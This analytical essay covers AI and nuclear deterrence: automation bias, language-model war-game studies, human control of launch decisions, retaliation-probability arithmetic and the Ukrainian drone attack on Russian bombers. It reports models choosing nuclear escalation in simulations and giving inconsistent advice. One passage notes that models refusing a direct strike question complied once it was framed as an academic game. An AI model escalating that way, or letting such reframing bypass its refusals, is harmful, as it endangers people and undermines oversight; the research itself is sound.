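More reliable machines may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI system that produced only one false alarm in an officer's career would give that officer almost no practice in doubting it.

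### War games played by language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could influence a nuclear decision even if they had no authority to launch weapons, for example by summarising intelligence or drafting options for a president. Researchers have therefore tested what they recommend in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

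At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe escalation, which became all-out war under a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

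GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, but those games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. The result is still worrying for launch on warning, where every decision has a deadline.

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a side that gained enough territory won. A side that made a concession therefore tended to lose territory immediately, and civilian deaths did not count against the winner. Payne's results show that these models would use nuclear weapons to win such a game, but they are much weaker evidence of what the models would recommend if the rules gave proper weight to the destruction.

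*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models written scenarios with a fixed list of responses and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

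The difference from Payne's results comes partly from the number of opportunities to use a nuclear weapon in each of his games. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so each had more than 30 opportunities. If the probability of use were 2 per cent each time, about half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the competitive rules, the repeated provocations and the different models.

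Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked only once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

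The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising and the language they reasoned in. They chose nuclear options in about 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The effect of language is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical crisis in which the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

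That experiment also showed a weakness in the models' safety training. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

These studies are good evidence that a model's advice can depend on chance, wording and deadlines, but not of what a president would do with that advice. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so nobody knows whether people would have threatened nuclear use less often. They cite an earlier war game between the United States and China in which models were sometimes more aggressive than human experts, but it had no nuclear options. Newer models may also behave differently from those tested.

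### In, on and out of the loop compared

The main difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is that, if the person does nothing, the weapons stay where they are in the first case and launch in the second.

Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm every 1,000 days. The person in charge runs out of time to judge one in ten of these alarms and correctly rejects 99 per cent of the rest. If the system can launch only with that person's approval (a human in the loop), a mistaken launch would occur about once every 300 years. If it launches unless the person stops it (a human on the loop), a mistaken launch would occur about once every 25 years, and with no human involved, about once every three years. Independent sensors would make mistaken launches much rarer in all three cases, but they would still be about 12 times as likely with a human on the loop as with a human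 in the loop.

In a real attack, launching by default becomes an advantage, because killing the people who could stop a launch would ensure that it went ahead.

| | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterring a planned attack | Strong if weapons and leaders are likely to survive | Somewhat stronger if the attacker believes the system is on | Strongest if the attacker believes the system is on and will stay on |
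| Resisting decapitation | Weak without backup commanders or orders left in advance | Strong if sensors and communications survive | Strong if sensors and communications survive |
| Avoiding accidental war | Best, though people may trust a false alarm | Poor when there are only minutes to intervene | Worst |
| Easing an opponent's fear in a crisis | Best, because a person may question an alarm | Poor | Worst, unless the system waits for nuclear explosions |

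The first row matters less than the second, because most attackers would expect surviving leaders to retaliate anyway.

The last row depends on what triggers a launch as well as on who controls the weapons. A system like Perimeter, which checks for nuclear explosions before it acts, is less likely to respond to a false missile warning than a frightened president who intends to launch on warning, so an opponent might reasonably prefer to face the system. But an opponent that expects either one to fire by mistake has more reason to strike first.

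### How much accident risk is worth accepting?

Automation makes nuclear war less likely only if it reduces the chance of a deliberate attack by more than it increases the chance of an accidental launch. An automatic system with a 0.1 per cent chance of launching by accident each year has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so over 30 years. If two rivals both have such systems, the chance of at least one accidental launch over the same period is about 6 per cent.

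In the false-alarm example, the daily chance of a real attack was 1 in 100,000, or about 0.36 per cent a year. An automatic system with a 0.1 per cent accident risk would have to prevent more than a quarter of these attacks to be worthwhile. If the chance of attack were 0.05 per cent a year, the system would do more harm than good even if it prevented every attack.

Automation helps mostly in severe crises, because even a modest chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack in calm times. Suppose a country expects one severe crisis in 30 years, with a 10 per cent chance that its opponent attacks, and automation adds a 3 per cent risk of war. Automation lowers the overall risk if it cuts the chance of attack to 5 per cent, but raises it if it cuts that chance only to 8 per cent.

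A government could reduce the accident risk by switching the system on only during a crisis. But during a crisis, forces are on alert, unusual signals are common, and an opponent has the most reason to interfere with sensors. The opponent may also become more frightened once it learns that the system is on.

Horowitz predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their weapons would survive an attack. He also expects most armed forces to be reluctant to hand control to AI, because they want their weapons to work and want to decide when to use them. He acknowledges there is little evidence yet. If he is right, AI that is good at finding missile trucks could lead their owner to automate control of its weapons, making an accident more likely.

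### What governments have promised

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have made some commitment to human control. The table summarises the main statements collected by the Arms Control Association.

| State | Statement | What it promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Report to the NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
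| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024, and white paper, November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and human responsibility for weapons systems |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it uses AI |
| France | Paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
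| Russia | Report to the NPT Review Conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by its top leaders |

Britain also signed the 2022 paper with France. India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but Jensen and colleagues do not list Israel or North Korea among the states that have done so.

Russia's position is the least specific of the five. It accepts human control as an important limit on military AI, but in 2024 it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Its 2026 wording could probably allow Perimeter, as long as a person in the bunker decided whether to fire.

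The wording of these commitments matters most for AI decision support, which shapes what leaders know and which options they see. The American and French commitments cover both the decision and the information behind it, while China's joint statement covers only the decision. A government could honor the joint statement even if its leader's only evidence of an attack came from AI.

Even the broader promises leave much undecided. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer should be allowed to give the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or whether a person must first examine the data and reach an independent judgement. They also ask how the software should describe its findings. If it detects an enemy fuelling a missile and reports this as "preparing to launch", an analyst may simply accept that conclusion, whereas the label "fuelling" would encourage the analyst to look for more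 evidence.

AI may already help to process missile-warning data in the American command system. Mineiro said in the CSIS debate that it does, but she was using a broad definition of AI and admitted to exaggerating her overall case for the sake of debate. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear operations are taking "a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis and planning.

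Conventional war shows how decision support can go wrong. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. Agahi warns against acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them, citing the strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people. A nuclear warning would leave much less time for such checks.

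Any agreement about decision support would also be hard to verify, since inspectors would have to see how a rival's officers used secret software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore emphasises limits that governments impose on themselves. American law offers a precedent. According to Depp and Scharre, Congress in the 1980s required a human decision before strategic missile defences could fire. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied funding to any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

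*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for regular reports and independent audits of how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations. It also calls for nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would probably strengthen human control more than a better definition of "in the loop" would, because an officer who doubted an alarm could wait to see whether any warheads arrived.

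## Combining the estimates into a judgement

For a single force, r is the product of the chances of survival, command, launch and arrival, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a submarine force has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, a 70 per cent chance of receiving its order, a 95 per cent chance of launching and a 90 per cent chance of getting enough warheads through. Its chance of retaliating is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 54 per cent, even though each step has at least a 70 per cent chance of success.

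An attacker facing several forces has to stop all of them. If the forces fail independently, the attacker's chance of doing so is the product of their separate chances of failing. They all depend on the same leaders, however, so the calculation should count the leaders' part only once:

r = chance that someone gives the order × (1 − chance that every force fails to carry it out)

### A large power with three forces

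This example uses an invented large power with silos, missile trucks and submarines. The chance that someone with authority survives the attack and decides to retaliate is set at 90 per cent. In the table, "survives" and "arrives" mean that enough weapons do so to cause damage the attacker finds unacceptable.

| Force | Survives | Order reaches it | Launches | Arrives | All four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
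| Silos | 30% | 90% | 95% | 70% | 18% |
| Trucks | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 46% |
| Submarines | 90% | 70% | 95% | 90% | 54% |

The chance that all three fail is 0.82 × 0.54 × 0.46, or about 20 per cent. That leaves an 80 per cent chance that at least one force can carry out an order, so r is 0.9 × 0.8, or about 72 per cent. In the earlier worked example, deterrence required an r of about 1 per cent in calm times and about 50 per cent in a severe crisis, so this state's r is high enough for both.

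It needs more than one force to pass the crisis test. Submarines alone would give an r of 48 per cent, and silos and trucks without submarines would give about 50 per cent, which is at the threshold.

These figures are pessimistic for a real superpower. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* estimates that at least 450 Russian warheads, and perhaps as many as 1,240, would survive.

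### A small state with 20 launchers

A small state's only nuclear force might be 20 missile trucks, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving a first strike. A surviving missile has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 50 per cent chance of getting past the attacker's defences, so each truck has a 2 per cent chance of landing a warhead. The chance that at least one truck lands a warhead is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the order goes out, r is about 20 per cent.

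That is twenty times the calm threshold and less than half the crisis threshold. A government planning an unprovoked attack should be deterred, but one that thinks it has an even chance of being attacked should strike.

The result depends heavily on how many nuclear explosions the attacker would accept. If it would accept one but not two, r falls below 4 per cent.

Missile defence could matter even more. Suppose the attacker has the 44 American interceptors described earlier, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, and fires eight at every missile. If the interceptors fail independently, r drops below 0.1 per cent, and the small state can no longer deter even a planned attack. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that none of the interceptors works against these missiles, perhaps because they cannot distinguish the warheads from the decoys, r is back above 3 per cent, and almost all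 of that comes from the chance of this shared flaw.

### Errors that forces share

Shared flaws can hurt the defender too. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of disarming each of three forces, it has only a 0.1 per cent chance of disarming them all. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a single breakthrough that exposes all three, the total rises to about 5 per cent, fifty times as high. Almost all the danger comes from the breakthrough, so making any one force a little harder to find would barely reduce the danger.

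Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, suggests what such a breakthrough might look like. He argues that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, now makes it possible to track moving targets, including missiles, submarines and groups of leaders. He compares this to a car insurer's phone app that can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison works better for missile-truck crews and leaders, who may carry phones or follow routines, than for a submarine under hundreds of metres of water. A breakthrough that exposed all of these targets would probably have to combine several advances, which makes it less likely but not impossible.

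Averaging r across the cases with and without a breakthrough is misleading, because the attacker will usually know whether it has made one. Even with a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the average is about 95 per cent, well above the crisis threshold. But an attacker that has made the breakthrough may put r close to zero, while one that hasn't faces near-certain retaliation. The defender can't tell which rival it is facing, so it has reason to worry about a breakthrough even when the average is high.

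An attacker that relies on one AI system for every estimate could get them all wrong at once. The same software might estimate where the enemy's missile trucks are, which sounds come from submarines, whether malware will block the order to retaliate, and which objects in space are warheads. These estimates could all fail together if the enemy corrupted the system's training data, or if its designers tested it only against their own idea of the enemy's camouflage.

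Suppose the system estimates r at 0.1 per cent, but the true r is 90 per cent if the system has a serious flaw. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a flaw, the attacker should put r at about 4.6 per cent, which is enough to deter a planned attack. The attacker would have to be about 99 per cent sure that the system has no such flaw for its estimate of r to fall below the calm threshold. In the severe crisis, the attacker could rationally strike even if it thought the system was slightly more likely to be flawed than sound.

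Testing could not easily establish that a disarming strike had a 99 per cent chance of success. An attacker would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, and nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target. Doubt about AI therefore protects a state much better against a calculating aggressor than against a frightened one.

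### How uncertain is enough?

An attacker can be deterred if it merely doubts that it could destroy every weapon before the victim retaliates. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) traces the term for this, "first-strike uncertainty", to Devin Hagerty, who used it to explain restraint between India and Pakistan. China relied on this kind of doubt for decades.

Assured retaliation is a stricter standard, requiring that some weapons survive and be usable even after a surprise attack on a force at its normal level of alert. Wu lists four ways to meet it: build a very large arsenal, operate quiet submarines at sea, launch silo-based missiles on warning, or keep missile trucks moving at random. In 2013 China did none of these, so Wu asked how much uncertainty was enough to deter an attack.

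He looked for the moment when other governments began to believe that China could retaliate. In 1971 Henry Kissinger said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 American intelligence credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. The main change was that China had deployed about 25 DF-3s, mobile missiles that needed liquid fuel, many service trucks and four hours of preparation.

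Chinese leaders took ten years longer to be convinced. Their missile troops could not yet launch without help from outside engineers, and the force did not enter combat duty until 1984. Foreign intelligence agencies could see the missiles but not the training problems, so they assumed the missiles worked. Wu thinks this gap in perception helped keep the peace, because each side overestimated the other. AI that gave an attacker a better view of how a force trained and operated could narrow the gap.

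The history is good evidence of what governments believed, but weaker evidence of why nobody attacked. During the border conflict of 1969, a writer known to work for the KGB hinted at a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. Wu finds that neither side then thought China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Zhou Enlai's reply did not mention nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union still held back. Something other than fear of nuclear retaliation, such as the prospect of a long war against a vast population, may have restrained it in 1969, and the same thing may have restrained it after 1974.

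### The case for near-certain retaliation

Many strategists think uncertain retaliation is too weak a deterrent to rely on. In 2006 Lieber and Press argued that the United States could disarm China and might be able to use that advantage to coerce it. According to Blair and Yali's *Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006), Lieber and Press believed the remaining risk of a failed strike would not by itself stop American leaders from trying one. Wu objects that their argument assumes perfect intelligence about where China's weapons are. He also criticises the opposite position, that any uncertainty will deter, because the chance of retaliation might be too low.

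Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95 per cent to feel reassured. Five per cent is above the formula's threshold for deterrence in calm conditions but far below its threshold in a crisis. Wu's argument is therefore convincing for planned attacks, but those who want near-certain retaliation are right to worry about crises.

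Wu's 2020 model simulates a first strike on China's nuclear forces and estimates what would survive. Wu found that China's retaliation was far from assured, and CSIS has since rerun the model for the forces China had in 2025 and those it might have in 2035. The model assumes that in a crisis China would send its missile trucks from their garrisons to underground sites, and that American sensors would have several chances to find them on the way.

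How many launchers survive depends heavily on alert status. Very few would survive a strike on the trucks in their normal peacetime posture. On high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. If China fired 30 warheads against today's 44 American interceptors, about ten would get through, using the earlier reliability figure. That would be a catastrophe for the United States, but a much better defence might stop an attack of that size.

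Even an attacker that trusted these results would have other reasons to hesitate. CSIS points out that if the United States kept half its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, a strike on China would use up too many of the rest. Conventional missiles would have to make up the shortfall, and they might already be scarce in a war.

China accepted some of this vulnerability on purpose. Wu (2019), in *Merits of Uncertainty*, argues that China's leaders prioritised political control of the weapons over their survivability. Keeping warheads apart from missiles makes an unauthorised launch very difficult, but it also makes a surprise attack on China more likely to succeed.

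### What China's build-up adds

In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) reports that China's stockpile has more than doubled from about 290 warheads in 2019, and that China has built about 320 new silos. He attributes the expansion mainly to fear that American weapons and missile defences had made the old force too vulnerable. China had designed that force to hit Soviet cities and had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States. After 2011, China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and so decided that the force no longer met their own standard of being able to retaliate reliably.

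This counts against the idea that China's leaders were content with uncertainty, at least once they had the United States in mind as the attacker. But it doesn't show that the old force failed to deter. In Healey's terms, China may have been trying to reassure its own leaders, which takes a much higher r than deterring an opponent does.

The build-up may also have other motives. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) reviews explanations that include great-power status, Xi Jinping's control over a shrinking circle of advisers, and a wish for more freedom of action in a war over Taiwan. She thinks China probably isn't seeking parity with the United States.

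China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, which fits a state that tolerates some uncertainty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) note in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Pentagon's forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 seems to extend the 2019 to 2023 growth rate. They add that the forecast depends on how many silos China fills and how many warheads each missile carries. If China keeps a large share of the new missiles armed and ready to fire, the case that it has abandoned its old standard will be much stronger.

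### Reacting before the threat exists

China began this expansion without waiting for proof that anyone could find all its missiles. Other governments may also react to AI before they have such proof, since building silos or training crews takes years and the proof might come too late. The table shows how the usual reactions would affect the small state with 20 launchers.

| Change | r |
| --- | --- |
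| None | 20% |
| Twice as many launchers | 33% |
| Better dispersal, doubling each launcher's chance of surviving | 33% |
| Delegated authority, raising the chance of an order from 60 to 90% | 30% |
| Higher alert, with a 30% chance of firing everything before the warheads land | 44% |
| More launchers, better dispersal and delegated authority together | 72% |

Higher alert gives the largest gain of any single measure, but it is also the most likely to turn a false alarm into a war.

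Scholars anticipated China's reaction. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American advances could push China to expand its arsenal or move to launch on warning. Wu (2015) predicted that better American missile defences would lead China to build more missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015) described pressure within the Chinese military for a higher state of readiness.

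China now seems to be doing all of this. In its November 2025 white paper, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, China calls American policies "severe threats" and promises better early warning, faster response and more survivable forces. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, says the Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos, though his team's satellite images do not yet confirm it. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes.

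The Pentagon thinks that Chinese radars can probably check such an alert. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, doubt that China requires two separate confirmations. To protect the force from a surprise attack, Chinese researchers are developing AI that combines data from several kinds of sensor into a single assessment. This can make detection faster and more accurate, but officers may be unable to tell whether the satellites and radars each detected an attack or whether one bad reading produced the result. If it was a bad reading, the error would carry into the decision to fire. Richter and Tom base this on technical journals, which may be a poor guide to secret procedures.

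Of the possible reactions, China seems least likely to delegate launch authority. Cheng argues that Xi would hesitate to give commanders advance permission to launch because he has purged the missile force and doubts the army's reliability. A leader who feared a surprise attack more than a coup might give that permission.

All these measures can frighten the other side. In the earlier worked example, the threshold is roughly equal to p, the attacker's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. A defensive measure therefore improves deterrence only if it raises r by more than it raises p. If the small state doubles its launchers, r rises by 13 percentage points. But if the opponent takes the new launchers as a sign of war and raises p from 10 to 40 per cent, the small state can no longer deter an attack.

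### Which estimate matters most

For the large power, r depends most on the chance that anyone gives the order to retaliate, because all three forces need that order. Halving this chance cuts r from 72 to 36 per cent. Halving the submarines' chance of surviving cuts r only to 61 per cent, and halving the silos' chance of surviving cuts it to 70 per cent. For the small state, r depends most on the quality of the attacker's missile defence, which can reduce it from 20 per cent to almost nothing.

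But p affects the answer more than any of these. If AI halves the chance that the large power's trucks survive, the large power's r falls to 64 per cent, which is still enough in the severe crisis. If instead the trucks are as safe as before, but the opponent comes to believe, because of rumours about AI, that its chance of being attacked is 75 per cent rather than 50, the threshold rises to about 75 per cent. An r of 72 per cent is then no longer enough to deter it.

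Governments can influence p without building anything. Wu's 2015 paper proposed that the United States publicly accept that it and China are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, to give Beijing more confidence in its deterrent. Such a statement would be hard to believe from a government also building Golden Dome.

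## Does the reasoning hold for AI-enabled conventional forces?

A country could also threaten to answer a first strike with drones, autonomous vehicles or cyber attacks. Suppose it hides 200 shipping containers full of attack drones, and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, 40 would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is negligible, so some retaliation is practically certain.

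That does not make r high, because r is the chance of damage the attacker finds unacceptable. In the 2026 war with Iran, about 10 per cent of some 700 ballistic missiles fired at Israel got through and 23 civilians died, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war*. That is about one death for every three missiles that got through. Wohlstetter's estimate for an unsheltered city implies roughly 90,000 deaths for each half-megaton bomb. Israel's shelters and sirens account for some of the difference, but it would be enormous without them.

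An attacker can also suffer a drone attack and keep what it won, whereas the earlier formula assumed that nuclear retaliation would wipe out the gain. In calm times, then, drone retaliation deters only if the expected damage exceeds the prize. Suppose each surviving container does damage worth 0.2, on the earlier scale where the prize is worth 10 and a nuclear attack does damage worth 1,000. Forty survivors would do damage worth 8, so the attacker would still gain by striking. The defender would need more than 50 survivors, which means hiding more than 250 containers.

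In a severe crisis, building more containers would give the attacker more reason to strike first. If the attacker sees an even chance that the defender will use all its drones first, each extra container adds 0.1 to the attacker's expected loss from waiting but only 0.04 to its expected loss from striking. To deter the attacker, the defender would have to hide its containers well enough for more than half to survive. Ellsberg had the same objection to unprotected missiles in Europe.

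Better searching also affects the two kinds of force differently, because conventional deterrence depends on how many weapons survive, while nuclear deterrence may need only one. If an attacker using AI finds 90 per cent of the containers instead of 80, it halves the damage it will suffer. For 20 nuclear missile trucks, the same improvement only lowers the chance that at least one survives from 99 to 88 per cent.

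### What an attacker would target instead of silos

An attacker might not need to find the containers if it could disable whatever they depend on.

| Target | What its loss would do | How the force could keep fighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | Stop large-scale planning, image analysis and retraining | Run smaller models on the drones, keep copies elsewhere |
| Communication links | Cut drones off from their operators and block the order to launch | Preset routes, orders given in advance |
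| Satellites | Remove positioning, fresh images and long-range links | Navigate by camera, use ground networks |
| Control stations | Kill or scatter the operators | Many small stations that move, more autonomy |
| Software | Disable every drone that runs it | Several versions written independently |

Data centres are the easiest of these to find because they are large, stay in one place and use a lot of power. How much an attacker would gain by destroying them depends on when the drones need them. A drone that already carries its maps and image-recognition software can fly without them. A force that relies on a central AI system to assign targets minute by minute would be much more vulnerable, and its data centres, like missile silos, would be fixed targets that give an enemy a reason to strike first.

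Iran shows how a force can resist decapitation with people instead of AI. In the mid-2000s, its Revolutionary Guards adopted what they called a mosaic defence. The National (2026) describes a command split into 31 cells, each able to operate if the others were destroyed. On the first day of the 2026 war, American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the head of the Guards, but Iran kept firing. The cells still needed some way to communicate. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute suggested in the Financial Times' *How Iran keeps firing missiles under bombardment* (2026) that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers.

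Delegating authority risks accidental escalation, and the risk would probably be similar if the authority went to software. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Guards had passed authority far down the ranks before the attack, and warned that mid-ranking officers could widen the war by mistake. Days into the war, Iran fired on Turkey, a member of NATO. A mistaken drone launch would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear one, so governments may accept more automation in conventional forces than in nuclear ones.

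Unlike 31 groups of officers, autonomous drones can all be disabled through a single fatal flaw if they run the same software, whether the defender has hidden 200 containers or 2,000. An attacker might need to capture only one drone to find such a flaw.

Writing two independent versions of the software would protect half the force. Keeping the drones disconnected would make them harder to hack, but also harder to repair once the owner discovered the flaw.

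### Retaliating with cyber attacks

Bombing can't destroy a cyber weapon, since copies can be stored anywhere. But the weapon's owner can lose access to the target, such as a command network. A country with ten routes into its opponent's networks, each with a 50 per cent chance of still working, will have about five when it needs them, and it may not know which ones.

Its opponent probably won't know about any of them, which makes cyber retaliation a poor deterrent. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with Perimeter. To be believed, a government would have to reveal something about its access, and the opponent could use that information to shut it out.

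The damage a cyber attack would do is also uncertain. Cyber attacks can do physical harm, as the Stuxnet virus did when it sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, notes that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. In the 2025 attack they supported a bombing raid, which is probably a better model than Stuxnet. A cyber attack could add to the damage from drones or help them get through, but few governments would call off a war they wanted because of an unspecified threat of cyber attack.

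### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

A country might also use conventional weapons in a first strike on nuclear forces. The closest real example came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby.

The preparation took 18 months. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Operation Spiderweb*, the SBU separately smuggled 117 drones and some wooden sheds into Russia, then hid the drones under the sheds' roofs in a rented warehouse. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying took the sheds near five bases. At a signal, the roofs opened and the drones flew out. One load exploded on its way to the Ukrainka base, near China, so the attack reached only four bases.

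Accounts differ on how much the drones did by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* says they found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) says human operators probably took over near the bases and steered the drones into particular aircraft. The control software in the released footage can fly a drone to preset points and send data to distant pilots over mobile phone networks. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and finished the mission using AI along a planned route.

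Janes' account is more convincing because it is based on the control footage and fits the SBU's statement. If that account is right, AI was mainly a backup in case of jamming. The attack depended more on smuggling and on Russia's own phone network, which Russia could have switched off around its bases. The AI would have mattered much more against a defender that did so.

The losses are also in dispute. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft, but Ukrainian government sources later said that 41 had been hit and at least 13 destroyed. Janes used videos and satellite images to count 12 aircraft destroyed (11 of them bombers), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) estimates that the attack put 12 to 14 bombers, about 20 per cent of those ready for combat, out of service at least temporarily.

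### What the attack means for nuclear forces

The attack did almost nothing to Russia's ability to retaliate. The destroyed aircraft included seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, a small share of the about 700 missiles and bombers that Russia uses to deliver strategic nuclear weapons. Hoffmann argues in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* that Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a full-scale nuclear war, and that it relies on submarines and truck-mounted missiles for its second strike.

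Russia's bombers were exposed partly because the country trusted in deterrence. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, writes that military planners thought an attack on the bombers unlikely because it could provoke a nuclear response. The planners had discussed shelters since 2022 but built none, although the New START treaty allowed hangars that did not obstruct monitoring. Only four airfields were suitable as permanent bases for the aircraft.

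The nuclear threat did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russia's bombers. CSIS judges that the attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, yet Russia gave no public sign of changing its nuclear posture. Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council concludes that analysts have exaggerated the risk that conventional attacks on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war. This one case is limited evidence for that conclusion, because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to follow up, and nobody in Moscow could have mistaken the loss of a few bombers for the start of a disarming strike. Massa also accepts that a state might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a large part of its arsenal.

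Russia's reactions have also varied with the target and with who it thought was helping. After Ukraine hit radars that warn of nuclear attack in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical" response and accused Washington of underestimating the danger. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that many satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on these systems meant to win a conventional battle could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike, which would raise p even if the attacker had no such plan.

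Smuggled drones would struggle to disarm a nuclear power that has submarines at sea or missile trucks on the move, because they could not reach the submarines and the trucks would be hard to find. But an attacker knows where to find submarines in port and trucks in garrison, and Starchak expects that similar operations could target both. Hoffmann thinks that destroying even one docked missile submarine would be a major blow and would cross a threshold that the bomber attack did not.

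The risk is therefore greatest for a country that keeps most of its nuclear force at base. China has done so for decades. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* reports that Chinese strategists worried about drones and nuclear survivability years before the Ukrainian attack.

An attacker would have to do much better than Ukraine did, however. Ukraine reached four of its five targets, and most of Russia's bombers survived. If an attacker had the same 80 per cent chance of reaching each of 20 nuclear bases, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of reaching them all. The long preparation also risks discovery. Even if each of 20 hidden loads had a 95 per cent chance of escaping discovery, the defender would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one and putting its forces on alert. War on the Rocks also describes such attacks as hard to carry out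 and repeat.

*Masters of the Air* (2024) makes a much bolder claim about conventional missiles and aircraft. It calls the evidence that the United States and its allies could use them to destroy Russia's and China's strategic nuclear forces "compelling – if not conclusive". That is hard to reconcile with the difficulty of finding submarines, or with Iran's success in keeping its launchers through weeks of bombing. The Ukrainian attack supports the claim only for weapons in known locations.

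### Why Iran's retaliation did not deter

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and called the attack a preemptive response to an imminent nuclear threat (ACLED, *Twelve days that shook the region*, 2025). In the sense used here, it was closer to a preventive strike, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to attack with.

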